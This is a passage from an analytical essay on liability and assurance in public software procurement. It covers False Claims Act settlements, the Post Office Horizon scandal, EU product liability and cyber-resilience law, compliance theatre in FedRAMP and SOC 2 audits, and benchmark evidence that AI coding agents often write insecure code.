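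The Illumina settlement of July 2025 is the most relevant to public software because it concerned flaws in the product itself. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million over machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that the machines' software had vulnerabilities, and that Illumina knew it had not built security into the design or given its product security staff enough resources. It also alleges that Illumina falsely claimed the software followed recognised security standards. Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

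No court tested the evidence against Illumina, so the settlement does not establish that selling vulnerable software is fraud. Almost all software has vulnerabilities, and the government's case depended on what Illumina knew and said about its own. A buyer that wants to use the Act against a supplier of AI-built software will therefore need specific statements from the supplier about how it checked the software.

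Insiders started many of these cases. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million, and a former Illumina director received $1.9 million. In 2022 a former Aerojet Rocketdyne employee pursued a case that ended in a $9 million settlement, HSToday reported. Employees like these can see when a company skips a test or ignores a warning. If coding agents replace much of a supplier's engineering staff, fewer people will be able to notice. The agents' activity logs might provide better evidence, but only if the supplier keeps them and somebody reads them.

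### What would the benefits contractor owe?

Suppose the benefits contractor bills the state $2 million a month. Each invoice includes $150,000 for testing every new release of the rules engine on a large set of invented households. The contractor stops the tests but keeps billing for them for two years. For simplicity, assume that the federal government pays 75% of each invoice, its usual share for running an approved Medicaid eligibility system. What the contractor owes is:

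liability = 3 × federal loss + number of false claims × penalty

At $20,000 per invoice, the penalties for 24 invoices come to $480,000. If the rest of the service was sound, the government's loss is the federal share of the cost of the missing tests, but if a court decided that the software was worthless without them, it could count the federal share of every invoice as the loss.

| How the court measures the loss | Federal loss | Three times the loss | Total with penalties |
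|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the missing tests | $2.7 million | $8.1 million | $8.58 million |
| Everything the government paid | $36 million | $108 million | $108.48 million |

The second measure would be hard to defend for a system that paid most families correctly. Companies that settle also usually pay less than three times the loss. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) announced a settlement over security failings on one network between 2020 and 2023. The *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) designates $972,628 of the $2,042,518.80 as restitution, so the company paid 2.1 times the restitution. At the same multiple, the benefits contractor would pay $5.67 million.

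This affects whether the Act deters cheating. If a company saves $1 by skipping work and pays $2.10 when it is caught, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds about 48%. The actual deterrent is stronger because the company also pays lawyers and may lose future contracts. Families who lost coverage would get none of the settlement. The state could try to recover its own 25% under the contract or a state version of the Act, which many states have.

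### When an agency keeps paying

In the Universal Health case, a Massachusetts clinic treated Yarushka Rivera through Medicaid. She had a bad reaction to a drug and later died of a seizure at 17. Her parents then discovered that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. They sued the clinic's owner, which argued that it could be liable only for breaking rules that the government had expressly labelled as conditions of payment.

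Thomas rejected that argument. If the government orders guns, he wrote, the supplier should know that the guns have to shoot, even if the contract doesn't say so. But he also refused to treat every labelled requirement as material. Government lawyers had argued that if a health contract required American-made staplers, a contractor that secretly used foreign ones could be liable for fraud. Thomas thought this went much too far. He wanted courts to look at how the government behaves when it learns of a breach.

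Thomas wrote that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the supplier broke a requirement, this is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. Suppose federal and state officials learn in March that the benefits contractor has stopped its tests, and the state still pays the April and May invoices in full. The contractor could later argue that the tests never affected anyone's decision to pay.

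This is hard on agencies that cannot safely stop paying because families depend on the system. But payment is only evidence, and the government can try to explain why it paid. Its explanation would be more convincing if it had objected in writing, set a deadline for resuming the tests and deducted $150,000 from each invoice in the meantime. A contract that fixes such a deduction in advance gives officials an alternative to paying in full or shutting the system down.

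Changes in policy can weaken a case too. A supplier that falsely signed the old federal form on secure development could cite the 2026 memorandum ending the mandate as evidence that the form never mattered much. Government lawyers could reply that, when the supplier signed, agencies were not supposed to use its software without the form.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much can depend on a contract's terms for access to records. Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu runs for the state-owned Post Office. The BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* reports that the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, between 1999 and 2015 over cash shortfalls shown by Horizon. Horizon's errors could make money appear to be missing, and Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024.

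Fujitsu held records that could have helped the sub-postmasters. Its director Paul Patterson told the public inquiry in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (2023) that the 1999 contract required the company to record all transactions in an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. But the sub-postmasters had no contract with Fujitsu, so they depended on the Post Office, which was accusing them, to request the data and share it.

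From the end of 2002, the Post Office could formally request data from Fujitsu through audit record queries. Each query covered one branch for at most 31 days, according to a Fujitsu procedure that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) published. The number of queries was limited each year, and Fujitsu treated any extra ones as the next year's.

Fujitsu (2024) told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that it did not charge for each query. The Post Office paid an annual fee for a wider security service, and the fee could rise if it wanted a higher query limit, so it had a financial reason to keep the number of queries down. An investigator who needed a long run of data used up several queries. A Fujitsu manager who negotiated these charges told the inquiry that he had no access to the query results. Some Post Office staff did not have the contract to hand. In *Audit Record Requests (Increase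 In Limits)*, Simpson (2008) was trying to find a copy of an agreement on banking queries that he thought was at least four years old.

Several Post Office witnesses suggested that these limits had affected their investigations. Fujitsu replied that the Post Office had agreed to the limits and could have renegotiated them at any time. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Post Office did have a choice. The missing data harmed the people the Post Office accused more than it harmed either organisation.

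The data also had gaps. In August 2000 tapes failed at both of Fujitsu's data centres, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu used other archives to reduce the resulting gap from six days to one. It kept audit data for only 18 months until January 2004, and for seven years after that. Patterson also said that Fujitsu could not confirm that a sub-postmaster could have learned from the data alone whether Horizon was working correctly.

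Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation. The Post Office settled with 555 sub-postmasters in 2019 for £57.75 million, much of which went on legal costs. By autumn 2025, payments under the later, publicly funded schemes had passed £1.2 billion. Fujitsu had still not contributed, although Patterson had told MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to. One critic asked in Computer Weekly why the company would feel any pressure to pay while the government kept extending its contracts.

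The Post Office could not easily leave Fujitsu either. Its attempt to replace Horizon with an IBM system failed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million, and the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract for £107 million. Lee Castleton, a former sub-postmaster, is now suing the Post Office and Fujitsu in the first case a victim has brought directly, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* (2026).

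The benefits agency could avoid some of these problems by giving anyone who challenges a decision a right to the relevant records, without a quota, and by requiring the contractor to keep them for as long as people can appeal. It would also need to keep each version of the rules engine. If AI agents change the code every day, nobody can explain a decision from a family's data without also finding the version of the code that made it.

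### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will give some injured people a direct claim against a software supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, whether installed or used over the internet. Open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects there.

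Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. Damage means death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or data that they did not use for work. It does not include money that a family loses because a system wrongly refuses it benefits. The family might have a claim if someone fell ill after going without medicine, but it would have to prove that the defect caused the illness.

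Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a public buyer cannot use it to recover what a failure cost it. A public insurer that paid for an injured person's treatment may be able to take over that person's claim, but the buyer still depends on its contract to recover any other losses. A supplier cannot use a contract to limit what it owes to injured people, so the benefits contractor's $24 million cap would not apply to their claims.

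The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant records, and if the supplier fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its role in the damage, if the claimant shows that the point to be presumed is likely. Sub-postmasters would have benefited from such rules, although many of their losses were financial and would not have qualified for compensation.

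A supplier can defend itself by showing that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A buyer's specification is not a law, so this defence is probably narrower than the American one.

If a coding agent introduces a defect, the company that supplies the finished software is liable just as if an employee had written the code. It is generally still liable if the defect arrived in a later update, because it controls the updates. Most countries will let suppliers argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but that defence will not excuse a bug that ordinary testing would have found.

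Suing the company behind the coding agent would be harder. The preamble to the directive treats source code by itself as information rather than a product, and the agent is not part of the finished system. A court would therefore probably reject the claim, although the question is untested. If a model runs inside the product, for example to read payslips, its developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component.

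### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to meet security standards for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. They must assess the risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to customers, but a court applying the Product Liability Directive will presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered.

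The timetable the EU adopted in 2024 has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products, so a public buyer will often have to rely on the manufacturer's word, as with the American attestation form.

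Article 5 requires member states to ensure that public buyers consider the Act's security requirements, including the manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities. It does not require buyers to choose the most secure product, and from December 2027 suppliers will be barred from selling non-compliant products anyway. Its main use may be to give procurement officers a legal basis for asking how quickly a bidder repairs flaws. Member states can also set stricter requirements for specific purposes, if these are necessary and proportionate.

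A European version of the benefits system might fall partly outside the Act, which covers cloud services mainly when they support a product the manufacturer supplies. Where the Act applies, the manufacturer has the same duties whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code. The manufacturer must check the packages its agents bring in and deal with the vulnerabilities they introduce. None of these duties concerns whether the system's benefits decisions are correct.

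## What has compliance theatre looked like, and what causes it?

Compliance theatre is activity that produces the record a rule requires without securing or testing what the rule is meant to protect. For example, a supplier can hold the right certificate, sign the right form and deliver a complete list of components without making its software any safer. The phrase adapts "security theatre", which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 2003 for measures that make people feel safer without actually protecting them.

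Suppose the contract for the benefits system requires the contractor to test every release of the rules engine on a set of invented households and to file the results. A fault still reaches real families. That could happen in at least four ways:

| What the contractor did | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Ran the tests and filed the results every week, but only on simple households that almost any version would get right | Compliance theatre |
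| Stopped testing and filed made-up results | Fraud |
| Tested a large and varied set, investigated every failure, and missed a rare combination of circumstances | Honest failure |
| Carefully tested new applications, which was all the contract required, while the fault was in renewals | Weak standard |

Theatre can happen without anyone lying. In the first row, the contractor's results are accurate, but they would look the same whether or not the rules engine worked. The categories can also overlap. Someone who makes up a test result commits fraud, and if the agency files that result without reading it, the agency's check is theatre.

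### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

In 2011 the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. Until then, each agency had vetted a service for itself, sometimes reading the same federal requirements differently. The administration created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, so that agencies could share one review. A service that entered through an agency went through three steps:

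1. The cloud company described how it met the federal requirements and hired an accredited outside firm to assess it.
2. An agency that wanted the service reviewed the evidence and decided whether to accept the risk of using it.
3. FedRAMP's own staff reviewed the whole package and decided whether to authorise the service for the rest of government.

An agency could start using the service after the second step. FedRAMP would list it on a public website as "in process", which other agencies could take as encouragement. FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with demand, so agencies began using many services this way.

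### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the review of GCC High from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

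FedRAMP's reviewers wanted data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that an intruder who intercepts the data cannot read it. Microsoft said diagramming every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to begin with Exchange Online, the email service. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption started and stopped. The reviewers then supplied a template, but they never got the detail they wanted, even for email. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

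John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". He agreed that something was always missing from the drawings, but said this was because FedRAMP had no standard for them. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information and provided comprehensive documentation throughout. The lack of a standard could explain why the first drawings were wrong, but it explains less after FedRAMP sent a template. People familiar with the technology said another reason was that Microsoft had built its cloud on decades-old code and its own engineers had trouble mapping it.

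Microsoft had hired two outside assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with clients or include in official reports. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms admitted privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended GCC High. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that its frank talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Microsoft says it knew of no such channel. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.

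In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole email from senior officials. That October FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation. His staff had held 18 detailed technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. Over three and a half years, that is less than three hours a week, which means much of the delay was waiting.

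By then the Justice Department relied on GCC High. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, who had earlier approved GCC High for the department, supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says that her hiring was unrelated to her decisions, and that she stands by the department's evaluation.

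Use of GCC High kept growing. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Defence contractors, including Boeing, bought it because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking their contracts.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team. These reviewers set the diagrams aside and tried to examine the evidence directly. They got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But refusing authorisation would affect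 several agencies that already used the product, they wrote, and they judged conditional approval "better value". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with continued oversight and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received the team's feedback and had since met the conditions. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when a reporter read them to him. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said it had made significant reforms since 2020. It also said that paying an assessor creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings.

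One of the unknown risks came to light in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-US citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft's security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, although the company says it told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice in government systems. The case is evidence that a check failed, but ProPublica does not report that attackers exploited the gaps FedRAMP worried about.

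### Was the approval theatre?

Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the outcome "security theater". GCC High is a borderline case of compliance theatre, because FedRAMP's reviewers asked about something important, refused weak answers for years and recorded their doubts. An agency that read the cover report would have learned a good deal about what nobody had checked.

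The authorisation itself fits the definition better. FedRAMP created it to show agencies that a service had met common requirements, but gave it to GCC High largely because agencies already used the product. A buyer that checked only the list of authorised services could not have distinguished GCC High from a service that had passed a full review. Although the review was a genuine check, the approval became theatre for anyone who relied on it without reading the warning.

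Nothing in the public account establishes fraud by Microsoft or its assessors. The Justice Department has alleged fraud in a different FedRAMP case. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention.

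### FedRAMP after the cuts, and FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, after the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut both. It has also reported record numbers of authorisations. Former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. More authorisations with fewer people could also mean a more efficient process, and the number of authorisations is consistent with either explanation.

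Officials have also narrowed the programme's stated purpose. A 2024 White House memorandum called for FedRAMP to be capable of rigorous reviews that validated companies' security claims. GSA now says that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Agencies with few security staff will have trouble deciding, and the reason for a central review was to save agencies from repeating the work.

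In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of FedRAMP. In the older process, a company writes a security plan, often hundreds of pages long, that explains how it meets each requirement. FedRAMP 20x replaces much of this writing with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service should do, such as encrypt its network traffic. Companies must show that they meet the indicators, using automated checks that run repeatedly where possible and produce results a computer can read. They also no longer need a federal agency to sponsor them.

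These changes address some of what went wrong with GCC High. An automated test of whether traffic is encrypted is better evidence than a drawing, and it can run again after every change. Without a sponsor, a service can also finish its review before any agency depends on it. But the cloud company still builds most of the checks. If it doesn't know every route that data takes through an old system, it may automate tests of only the routes it knows and report a perfect result. Someone with enough time and skill still has to look for what the tests leave out.

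### Delve and the SOC 2 reports

Private companies have their own widely used security check, the SOC 2 report. An accounting firm uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine how a company protects its customers' data, then gives an opinion. A Type II report covers several months or more, and the auditor must test whether the company's safeguards worked during that time. Business customers often won't sign a contract without one, and a public agency can ask for one too.

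Several companies sell software that helps to gather the evidence. Two MIT students left university in 2023 to found one of them, Delve, which was later valued at $300 million. In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed Delve's customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential draft audit reports. Three months later, an employee of one customer analysed the files in *Delve*, published under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). The employee accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions for them, supplying customers with made-up evidence and sending the reports to firms that signed without checking.

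DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, for one stock sentence about software that scans devices, and found it in 493. Corporate Compliance Insights summarised the main allegation as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical, which is a broader claim. Two reports can share a sentence, or even most of their wording, and still describe different tests.

The 259 Type II reports among the files are stronger evidence. All of them gave the same test conclusions, including the same grammatical error in a sentence about security incidents. According to every report, the company had made no significant changes to key staff roles and lost no customers in the period. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without changing a key role. If the companies were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so would be:

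0.95<sup>259</sup> ≈ 1 in 590,000

Even at 99% per company, the chance would be only about 7%. These identical conclusions are therefore unlikely to have come from testing each company individually. Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its business.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues audit reports. Delve said that licensed auditors test the safeguards independently and write the final opinions, and that reports look alike because customers adopt the same standard safeguards. It described its pre-written board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit. This could explain the shared wording, but it could explain the shared conclusions only if they were placeholders that auditors later replaced with their own. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report, found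 no difference except the auditor's digital signature, and said the same was true of the others. Working papers could settle whether the auditors reached their own conclusions, but the leak did not include them.

Delve's founders changed their tone in early April 2026. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. He also blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" by someone who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data. Both parts could be true. Someone who obtained files improperly may still have described them accurately, and a company may drop an auditor without having helped it to cheat.

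Delve has offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc. reported that customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were switching to rivals. This coverage reports no ruling by a court or regulator and does not prove the central allegation.

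The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem of fast, high-volume audits. In the United States, accounting firms review one another's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance for these reviewers. It encourages them to examine several SOC 2 audits at any firm that does many, according to CertPro, and to look at how the firm uses templates and automation. A reviewer who reads only one report may not notice that the firm's other reports have the same conclusions. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January, Journal of Accountancy reported.

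### The checked company pays the checker

An assessor that annoys its client may lose the next job to a more lenient rival, as with the laboratories that certify products. The assessors of GCC High reportedly shared their doubts with FedRAMP in private, but their official recommendation was favourable. In the SOC 2 market, competition also lowers the price of an audit. DeepDelver reports that a director of one certification firm offered a SOC 2 report and a certificate for the international standard ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across the two standards.

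The best evidence that payment matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements as a check. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from payment alone. Emissions measurements are also easier to repeat than security assessments. But a government could copy the whole arrangement for software by choosing the assessor, charging the supplier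 a fixed fee and re-examining a sample of the work.

Bergin argued, fairly, that FedRAMP should take up its complaints about Kratos with Kratos, since FedRAMP approves the assessment firms. If a government accredits assessors and then distrusts their reports, the supplier pays for a check that neither side can rely on. FedRAMP's confidential channel gave its staff useful information, but it also let assessors keep their doubts out of the reports that agencies would read.

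### Documents are easier to count than security

Managers can count authorisations, completed forms and days to approval, but nobody can count the attacks that a good review prevented. People under pressure to show results therefore tend to produce more of what their managers can count. FedRAMP's director has said that its remaining staff are "entirely focused on" delivering authorisations at a record pace. Delve also sold speed, and its salesperson told DeepDelver's company that ten hours of work would replace the usual hundreds.

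The GovAI Coalition's FactSheets had the same problem, as staff mainly checked that suppliers had filled them in. The White House gave this problem as one reason for ending compulsory attestations, which it called "accounting processes". But removing a form does not by itself give officials a better measure of security, and they may count something else instead.

Reviewers can still get useful information from documents. FedRAMP's first team wanted the diagrams because drawing them would have forced Microsoft to work out where its data was unprotected. But by the third year, FedRAMP and Microsoft were arguing about the diagrams themselves. The second team set the diagrams aside, looked at how Microsoft handled vulnerabilities, and found serious problems within months.

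### The buyer cannot afford to refuse

A simple comparison shows why officials approve a system they don't trust. An official who weighs only the costs should refuse it if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious failure, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *C* is the cost of doing without the system. When GCC High reached FedRAMP in 2020, few agencies used it and *C* was fairly small. By late 2024, refusing it would have disrupted several agencies and a large part of the defence industry.

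Wider use also increased *L*, because more sensitive data was at risk, so it changed the pressure on officials without necessarily changing the right decision. The harm from refusal was certain and immediate, and angry agencies and contractors would have blamed FedRAMP for it. A breach might never happen, and much of the loss would fall on other people. FedRAMP's staff also could not estimate *p*. One reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team couldn't "even quantify the unknowns".

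The state would face the same choice if it put the benefits system into service and only then asked for proof that the rules engine worked. It can keep some power to insist on evidence by running the old system alongside the new one until the checks are finished.

### Nobody compares the record with what happened

A check can be useless for years without anyone noticing if nobody looks, after a failure, at whether the supplier had passed it. Journalists are often the first to look. In April 2026 Context AI, which makes tools for training AI agents, disclosed a security incident that led to a data breach at the web hosting company Vercel. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* then established that Context AI had obtained its security certifications through Delve.

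This is weak evidence against Delve, because companies with careful auditors also suffer breaches. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents among all of Delve's customers and among similar companies that used other platforms. Insurers may have such data, and public buyers could collect it by recording which certificates a supplier held at the time of each incident.

Buyers also rarely test the records they receive. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report and only ticked an internal box. Others asked for the report of a penetration test that the company claimed on its online security page to have done. The company had done only an automated scan, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. Asking for the evidence exposed a false claim that the audit report had not. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern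 Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves, which gives buyers their own reason to ask.

### Does routine compliance still raise the minimum?

Many security specialists defend routine compliance by arguing that most attacks exploit neglect, such as missing updates and weak passwords. A checklist can get these problems fixed at companies that would otherwise do nothing, even if it never stops a skilled attacker.

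Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, including the Lancaster University study of its controls and the fall in incidents among firms in St James's Place's network. The spread of basic security features during the "C2 by '92" years also fits this view.

Even DeepDelver's hostile account describes some real security work. Employees at the author's company spent about two hours each on background checks, training and securing their laptops. Some of them might never have done this if customers had not demanded a SOC 2 report. But DeepDelver also says Delve marked these tasks complete for employees who had done none of them. If so, the requirement improved security only where employees happened to do the work.

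GCC High's supporters had a similar argument. The Justice Department regarded Microsoft's cloud as an improvement on the old government data centres, and Microsoft says it fixed the problems reviewers found where it could. An imperfectly reviewed cloud may well be safer than a neglected agency server. But no one published a comparison of the two, and FedRAMP did not present its authorisation as one.

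The defence is strongest for simple controls that someone can inspect, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. It is much weaker for questions that need judgement, such as whether a company understands how data moves through its own cloud or whether a rules engine applies the law correctly. An agency can use a checklist to confirm that the contractor has a testing procedure, but it has to look at the tests to know whether they would catch a mistake.

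### Questions that expose theatre

A buyer can start by asking whether anyone has ever failed the check. Delve told DeepDelver's company that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. How much a perfect record means depends on its length. If nobody has failed in *n* independent audits, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about:

3 ÷ *n*

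If an assessor has failed nobody in 20 audits, its true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, so the buyer can conclude little. If it has failed nobody in 300, the rate is probably below 1%, and the buyer should ask why almost everybody passes. There may be a good reason, since many auditors let a company fix its problems before they write the final report. The buyer should then ask how many companies had to fix something, what it was, and how many gave up, because an assessor that does real work will have plenty of examples.

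A government can also ask for two reports by the same assessor, with the companies' names removed, and compare the findings. The reports may list identical safeguards, but the test results should differ because two companies rarely have the same staff, systems and mistakes. Suppliers may refuse to share other customers' reports, but a government that buys from many suppliers will already have some.

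The buyer should also pick one claim and ask for the evidence behind it. For the benefits system, that might be the full output of last Tuesday's tests, including the failures and what the contractor did about them. A contractor that does the work can produce this quickly. A summary written specially for the request is a bad sign, as are months of delay.

It helps if the agency speaks to the assessor without the supplier present and asks what the assessor could not examine. FedRAMP learned more about GCC High this way than from the official assessment. The agency should require the assessor to include the answer in the report, so that the next buyer can read it.

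To test its own process, an agency could secretly add an invented household to the contractor's test set and give it a wrong expected answer. If the next report shows that every test passed, either nobody ran the tests or the rules engine has the same error, and the agency needs to find out which.

Finally, before signing the contract, officials should write down what they will do if the supplier fails. If they would in fact use the system anyway, they should arrange an alternative or delay the launch, because the supplier will probably realise this too.

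## Does code written by AI carry different risks?

People wrote the code behind Horizon, SolarWinds' Orion and the state systems that checked Medicaid renewals by household. Buyers of AI-built software need to know whether it fails in new ways, or in the same ways but more or less often. AI agents clearly write a lot of insecure code when nobody mentions security, but comparisons with human programmers have produced mixed results.

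### How much code does AI write?

Developers on GitHub propose changes as pull requests, which other people can review before accepting. AI agents drafted more than 40% of these requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. However, this is a share of requests, not of lines of code, and people may rewrite a draft before accepting it.

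In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI wrote or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report higher figures, each putting AI's share of its new code at 75% or more, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). All three companies sell coding models, so they have a reason to advertise such numbers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured.

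The share is lower but rising fast in the open-source packages that other software depends on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million important repositories and found agents named as co-authors on 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. Even if the benefits contractor banned coding agents, it would probably still import some code written by agents.

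Governments have tested AI mainly as an assistant to their own programmers. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people in 50 British departments and agencies tried GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, and saved an average of 56 minutes a day. They used only 15% of the generated code without editing it, according to Government Technology's *Government coders using AI to save time*. The trial therefore provides little evidence about contractors whose agents write most of a system.

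### What agents can do alone

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates them by the longest tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cited a figure of 12 hours. By November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Agents can also rebuild large parts of existing programs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks. In the largest third of the tasks, the researchers removed part of a real program, on average 4,120 lines in 14 files, and asked the agent to write it again from a description. The agents worked without human help or internet access and had one attempt. Across all the tasks, their code passed the functional tests between 73.6% and 91.3% of the time.

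Real users supervise agents more closely than that. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. In 41% of the sessions, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

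### Code that works but is insecure

Wu and colleagues built their tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they asked agents to write a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked, and replayed an attack to see whether the original vulnerability was still there.

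The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of the tasks. The other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. In one task, agents had to write a feature that imported YAML files. Kimi K3 wrote the feature, tested it 33 ways and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it used a file reader that let a malicious file create objects of the attacker's choosing. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe reader for the same task.

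Every task behind these percentages contained a known trap, and the researchers favoured complicated ones, so the percentages do not describe ordinary code. No human programmers attempted the tasks for comparison. Each trap came from a mistake that developers had already made in a real program, and some agents repeated the mistake because they remembered the original code and reproduced it with the vulnerability.

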